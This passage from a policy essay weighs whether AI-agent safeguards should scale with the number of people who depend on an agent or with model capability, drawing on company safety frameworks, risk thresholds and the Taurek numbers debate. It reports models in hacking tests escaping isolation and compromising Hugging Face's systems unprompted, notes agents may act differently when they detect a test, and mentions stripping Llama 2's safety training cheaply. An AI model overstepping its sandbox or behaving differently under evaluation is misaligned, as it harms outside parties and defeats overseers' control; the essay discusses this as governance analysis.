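The monitor should be ordinary software, because one that used the same language model could fail along with the agent. Staged release protects against a faulty new version of the model only if the supplier's contract lets the hospital group delay that version.

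Nagaraj and Lee advise companies not to treat agents that share a model as independent risks. If each of 100 agents could lose $2,500 in a bad month, a company should plan for a combined loss of $250,000, because all 100 may have their bad month at the same time.

### Cost, evasion and box-ticking

The amount of testing that grading requires depends on how many agents end up in the top tier. Suppose a hospital group has 200 agents and, as in Liu and colleagues' examples, four in seven are in the top tier. If outside testers can validate 20 a year, they will need almost six years to validate those agents. Liu and colleagues argue that stricter rules lead to better products in the long run, because developers learn of serious risks early enough to deal with them. That may be true, but it does not reduce the wait for testing. Since most agents have few dependents, limits based on the number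 of dependents would leave most agents in the personal tier and let testers spend their time on the others.

The work for a popular agent costs little per person. In the earlier example, it was $19 a year for each of 6,000 nurses. The top tier also doesn't have to mean perfection. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a policy of making each service reliable enough for its purpose but no more so, because extra reliability takes time from other improvements.

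A more serious problem is that an owner could evade a higher tier by registering one agent as 150 separate ward agents, each with 30 patients. To prevent this, the hospital could count all copies that share a model, instructions or an update schedule as one agent. An owner who separates the copies so that no single fault can stop them all has reduced the risk and deserves some credit. But copies that use the same model would still count as one agent for any risk that comes from the model.

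The easiest way to avoid the rules is not to register. Penalties may only encourage people to hide their agents. Registration would be more attractive if it took a few minutes, needed no approval in the personal tier and came with something useful, such as a login for the agent and a backup of its instructions. The hospital could then refuse chart access to agents without such a login, although a nurse could still run one through her own login.

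Box-ticking is hardest to prevent when owners grade themselves and nobody checks the result. Nagaraj and Lee say reviewers need the skill to find weaknesses, independence from the team that runs the agent, and the authority to block it. They also warn that an agent may behave differently when it detects a test, so some tests should closely resemble ordinary use.

Reviewers should ask for results as well as documents. A plan for switching off the agent is weaker evidence than a record showing that the night shift switched it off in four minutes and gave every dose on time. Conditional approvals also need an expiry date. If JPMorgan's approval of its spreadsheet-based model had expired after three months, someone would have had to ask why staff had still not automated the spreadsheets.

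## Should dependents or capability set the safeguards?

A medication agent that serves 4,500 patients and a model that can break into hospital computers could both kill people. The agent is dangerous because so many patients rely on it, but the model would be dangerous even with only one user. A rule based only on the number of dependents would require hardly any safeguards for the model, and a rule based only on capability would require hardly any for the agent.

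### The case for breadth

The argument for grading agents by their number of dependents has four premises, and they do not all support the same rule.

The most basic reason to base safeguards on dependents is that harm grows with their number, which is the reasoning behind the 1/N rule. But dependents differ in how much they stand to lose, so this reasoning supports weighing each person's loss, not just counting the people.

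Copies of one agent also share failures, so when a faulty update stops all 6,000 at once, harm can grow faster than the number of people who depend on them. This would not hold for 6,000 agents with different models, instructions and suppliers.

Rigorous safety engineering takes fewer resources per person as the number of users grows, but only for work that people do once and every copy of the agent shares. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If a monitor checks every request, the computing it needs rises with the number of requests, so adding users doesn't reduce the amount needed per person.

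Finally, society owes more to people who cannot opt out. The first nurse chose her agent and can stop using it, but her patients never had a choice. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list the consent of those affected among the grounds for accepting a risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They also note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools and hospitals. This is a good reason to count dependents instead of users, but it doesn't justify raising safeguards as the number of dependents grows, because one patient who cannot opt out has as strong a claim as each of 4,500.

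### The case for capability

Breadth, the number of people who rely on an agent, doesn't measure how many people someone could attack with it. A criminal could use an agent to shut down a power grid that serves ten million people, even if none of them depends on the agent. A supporter of breadth could instead count everyone the agent might harm, but that number would depend on what the agent can do, so breadth would no longer be distinct from capability.

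Dangerous models can also do harm before they have any customers, so safeguards triggered by the number of users can come too late. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal tests of hacking skills, run with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

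Capability thresholds can apply this early. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

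Early action matters most for models that anyone can download. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw the copies. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

The number of users does affect the risk of misuse. If one user in a million would use a model for an attack (q), the chance of at least one attacker among U users is

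1 − (1 − q)ᵁ

If one user in a million is an attacker, the chance of having at least one is 0.01% with 100 testers, 63% with a million users and more than 99.99% with ten million. Limiting access therefore greatly reduces the chance when there are few users, but growth from ten million users to 100 million hardly changes it. If a single attack would be a catastrophe, the strongest safeguards have to be in place long before a model becomes popular. The calculation assumes that attackers join at random, whereas a determined one would try to be among the first users, or steal the model.

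This is a strong argument for special rules on capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, but it does not show that a model without such capabilities is safe to depend on.

### What the company frameworks measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that sets out when their models need extra safeguards. All three rely mainly on capability.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. Three describe what a model can do: help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, or automate the work of top research teams. The fourth covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and are autonomous enough to make sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects the fourth to apply first to systems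 that AI companies use heavily, and perhaps later to systems in government.

This fourth threshold comes closer to measuring dependence than anything else in the three frameworks. But it doesn't specify a number of people, and it covers only sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, so it would not apply to a medication agent that simply stopped working.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, Anthropic is also committed to less than it once was. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

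OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin.

The number of victims does matter in the 2025 text, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An outage of a very popular medical agent could conceivably cause that much harm. However, the framework tracks only "net new" harms, meaning those that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Ordinary software failures could already harm thousands of patients in 2021, so the outage would not qualify.

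Scale appears in OpenAI's documents mainly as a stage of deployment. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges safeguards by stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection "at scale" after release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is tied to legal requirements, relies on compute thresholds.

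Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to considering reach. If a model crosses a capability level for misuse, the "scope of the deployment" is one of several factors Google weighs when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may also skip its usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. But the framework treats a model that reaches none of the capability levels as acceptable, however many people will use it. After release, an increase in users alone does not lead to a new assessment, though new capabilities can.

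None of these thresholds is a number of users or dependents, partly because the frameworks deal only with the most severe risks. Anthropic and Google both say that other policies cover the rest. A model can therefore pass all three frameworks without anyone having shown that it is reliable enough for 100 million people.

Many experts would use a wider range of measures. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 experts conducted in late 2024. They generally agreed that different thresholds should use different metrics, including the setting in which people use a system, and that not all thresholds need to be properties of the model. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

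### Four test cases

Four invented agents show where each basis of grading fails.

| Agent | Graded by capability | Graded by users | Graded by dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent with one user | High | Low | Low |
| Prescription agent with 100 million users | Low | High | High |
| Alarm agent for 30 patients on life support | Low | Low | Low |
| Unit converter inside 4,000 other agents | Low | Low | High, if someone traces them |

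One engineer uses the security agent to test her own company's network. The agent can find and exploit unknown flaws, so if someone stole it, or it attacked the wrong network, the damage could reach millions of people. It is in a high tier because of its capability, not because of how many people depend on it.

Suppose an agent that asks pharmacies to renew repeat prescriptions has 100 million users and runs on a small, old model. If a faulty update stopped it for a week and 1% of users ran out of medicine before they noticed the failure, a million people would go without. Safeguards triggered by capability thresholds would not apply to this agent because its model is not capable enough, and a more capable model might even fail less often.

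The alarm agent listens to the ventilators of 30 patients and decides which alarms to pass on to a nurse. Its model is weak and it has few dependents, so it falls in a low tier on every measure in the table, yet one missed alarm can kill within minutes. Medical device rules handle this case better because the urgency of the patient's situation is one of their criteria. A supporter of breadth could also multiply the number of dependents by depth. If a missed alarm does 100,000 times as much harm as a late reminder, 30 patients count as much as three million people who rely on reminders.

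The converter only turns milligrams into micrograms. Suppose each of the 4,000 agents that contain it serves 900 patients, and no two agents share a patient. The converter then has 3.6 million dependents, although each agent is below the 1,000-patient limit for the organization tier proposed earlier. Giving the converter the highest tier of any agent that relies on it would not be enough, so someone has to add up the patients across all the agents.

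Depth matters here too. If the converter disappeared, programmers could replace it as quickly as left-pad, but a misplaced decimal point could give patients ten times the right dose without anything appearing to be broken. A program this simple is easy to test thoroughly, so a high tier would put little burden on its maker.

### Equal protection for small groups

The most serious moral objection to setting safeguards by breadth is that it gives people in small groups less protection. In the earlier cost example, it made sense to let the first nurse's agent miss one reminder in 100 and the hospital group's agent only one in 30,000. Her agent would be 300 times as likely to miss a reminder, although her patients need their insulin as much as the hospital group's patients do.

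Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since 1977, when John Taurek published *Should the Numbers Count?* In his example, one person needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. He argued that nobody suffers the loss of five lives, so the number of deaths is not in itself a reason to save the larger group.

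Derek Parfit replied that each of the five matters as much as the one, so five deaths are worse than one. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed another answer, which does not require adding up lives. The claim of the one person balances the claim of one of the five. If a coin toss still settles the decision, the other four have made no difference to it.

This dispute matters for agents only when protecting one group takes something away from another. If outside testers have time to test only one agent, they may have to choose between one with six patients and one with 4,500. Taurek's critics have the better argument here, because six of the 4,500 patients would balance the smaller agent's six, and a coin toss would give the remaining 4,494 no weight. But most of the safety work added because more people depend on an agent takes nothing from small groups. The hospital group's hazard analysis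 leaves the first nurse's patients no worse off, and it helps them if she switches to the group's agent.

The best reply to the objection is to first limit the risk to each person, however many people depend on the agent, and then add safeguards as that number grows. Koessler and colleagues note that Britain's nuclear industry, for example, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as unacceptable.

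Suppose the same limit applied to the alarm agent, each patient had ten life-threatening alarms a year, and one missed alarm in five were fatal. The highest acceptable chance of missing an alarm would be

0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.2) = 0.00005, or one in 20,000

The answer is the same for one patient as for 30. By the rule of three, confirming a miss rate of at most 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 alarms without a miss. Thirty patients have only 300 alarms a year, so this would take 200 years. The hospital would instead have to test the agent on recorded alarms or keep the ventilators' own alarms switched on as a backup.

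Small groups can often meet such a limit without expensive engineering. If the first nurse catches 95% of missed reminders by checking the chart, her patients miss one dose in 2,000 because of the agent instead of one in 100. Some inequality would remain above the minimum, but removing it by bringing her agent up to the hospital group's standard would cost about $114,000 a year and prevent only about $1,000 of harm.

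### Growth, cost and counting

Another objection is that users arrive before anyone can add safeguards. OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in four days, while a serious hazard analysis takes weeks. The cap on dependents proposed earlier solves this problem for an agent that runs on its maker's servers.

A cap does not work for software that people download. The fairest solution is to grade it before release by the number of people it could plausibly reach. Toh and Jain propose something similar for systems that lack safety evidence. A regulator could provisionally place such a system one tier higher until its developer supplies the missing evidence. Many free projects never become popular, so developers would need a quick way to show that theirs is unlikely to.

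Thresholds can also favor large companies. Suppose the top tier costs $2 million a year and starts at one million dependents. A company that has just reached the threshold pays $2 per dependent, while a rival with 100 million pays two cents. Still, the smaller company paid none of this before it reached the threshold, whereas a capability threshold can impose costs before the first sale. More tiers with smaller cost increases between them would help, as would shared testing facilities.

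The rival would still have an advantage, which is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. If the rules drove out smaller suppliers, everyone would depend on the same agent and have no alternative when it failed.

Finally, critics can object that nobody knows how many dependents an agent has. A rough estimate is often enough, because the tiers proposed earlier are about a hundredfold apart. The earlier cost formula also shows how much a bad estimate costs. If an owner underestimates the number of dependents by a factor of k, the best failure rate for the wrong number is k times too high, and the extra yearly cost is

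c × (k − 1 − ln k)

With c at $20,000, a hospital group that counts only a tenth of its dependents loses about $134,000 a year, mostly through harm to patients. If it counts ten times too many (k = 0.1), it wastes about $28,000 on unnecessary rigor. An owner who is unsure should therefore use the higher estimate. That rule does not help an owner who doesn't know that other agents rely on the output, as with the nurse's handover list.

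### Measuring both as risk

Capability and breadth both matter because they affect risk, so a regulator could set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on training compute, capability and risk. Training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk, so they would use it only as an initial filter. Capability is a better guide. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For instance, it might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

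One recommendation is that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to choose capability thresholds. A company would map the ways a capability could lead to harm and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk became too high. It would then make most of its decisions by testing capabilities, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

The same method could produce a threshold for breadth. Suppose an agent fails completely on one day in 10,000, each such failure kills one dependent in 100,000, and the regulator tolerates one expected death per century. The limit is

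0.01 ÷ (365/10,000 × 1/100,000) ≈ 27,000 dependents

Beyond that number, the owner would have to make failures rarer or less deadly. A fallback that prevented nine in ten of those deaths would raise the limit to about 270,000.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a common measure helps companies spend safety money consistently across different dangers. Estimates may be more reliable for everyday failures than for catastrophes, since hospitals have records of missed doses and outages but nobody has records of pandemics caused with AI. The chance that all copies fail at once is still hard to estimate.

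Companies would have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also criticize companies for asking mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm is. The likelihood depends on things outside the model, such as how many malicious people can use it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

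Another proposal is to regulate AI companies as a whole. A law might cover every developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, and require it to manage the risks of all its models, including those it never releases. Regulators would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. California's and New York's laws partly take this approach, since their heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue.

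Anthropic already does some of its reporting this way. It says it will publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models together, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It also recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must provide risk analyses, and that these bodies spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

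This approach suits dangers that arise inside a few large AI companies, such as the breach at Hugging Face. But a company's research spending is a poor guide to how many people depend on its products. The approach would cover the maker of the security agent, and perhaps the maker of the prescription agent, but it would miss a hospital that built the alarm agent itself and a volunteer who maintained the converter.

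*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* argues that every organization that adopts AI needs its own people responsible for safety. Many failures depend on the data and permissions an organization gives an agent, which the model's developer never sees. The author, a career security specialist at a software company, may be inclined to value this kind of work, but the nurse's agent supports the argument, because no test its supplier could run would reveal that a pharmacy had begun to rely on her list.

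The essay's best precedent comes from banking. Since 2011, US regulators' guidance has held banks responsible for the risks of the financial models they use, even if a vendor built them. Even a small bank has to do some independent scrutiny of its models. The amount required increases with how much the bank relies on a model, not with how many of its customers would suffer if the model failed.

### Four ways to combine them

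Most regulators would want to use both capability and breadth, and how they combine the two can completely change the result. Suppose each has four tiers, with the security agent in tier 4 for capability and tier 1 for breadth.

| Rule | Result for the security agent | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two tiers | Tier 4 | Every top-tier safeguard, including a second supplier and six months' notice for one user |
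| Product of the two | 4 out of 16, the lowest quarter | Little more than an entry in a register |
| Matrix | Whatever regulators have written for that combination | Protection against theft and misuse, without a second supplier |
| Minimum plus additions for breadth | The minimum | Little more than an entry in a register |

Multiplying the scores fails because a low score on one measure offsets a high score on the other. The prescription agent, with a 1 for capability and a 4 for breadth, would also score 4 and have almost no safeguards. Multiplying makes sense for quantities such as the number of dependents and the harm to each, where a zero for either means no harm, but not for these scores, because one user can be enough for a catastrophe.

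Taking the higher tier avoids this mistake. Toh and Jain use the highest tier a system reaches on any of four scales, which cover capability, autonomy, field of use, and the system's purpose and safety record. None of them counts users, but a fifth scale could.

The rule's weakness is that capability and breadth call for different safeguards. In Toh and Jain's scheme, higher tiers have more restricted access, and only vetted organizations may use systems in the top tier. That is sensible for the security agent. But if breadth put the prescription agent in the same tier, the rule would deny access to the agent to the 100 million people it was meant to protect.

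A matrix can match the safeguards to the danger, but regulators would have to write and justify 16 combinations, or 64 if they added four levels of depth. A minimum set of safeguards for everyone, with additions for breadth, is much simpler. It also answers the equal-protection objection, as long as the minimum limits the risk to each person, and that limit would cover the alarm agent too. But this approach fails for the security agent unless it includes a separate list of additions for capability.

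With both lists, the security agent would get protection against theft and misuse, the prescription agent would get staged releases and a practiced fallback, and an agent in the top tier on both measures would get all of these safeguards. Two lists could still miss problems that arise only when an agent is both highly capable and widely depended on. The usual response to a dangerous model is to withdraw it quickly, but people who depend on an agent need months of notice. If a model that millions of patients relied on turned out to be able to attack hospitals, its supplier could not both withdraw it quickly and give those patients enough notice.
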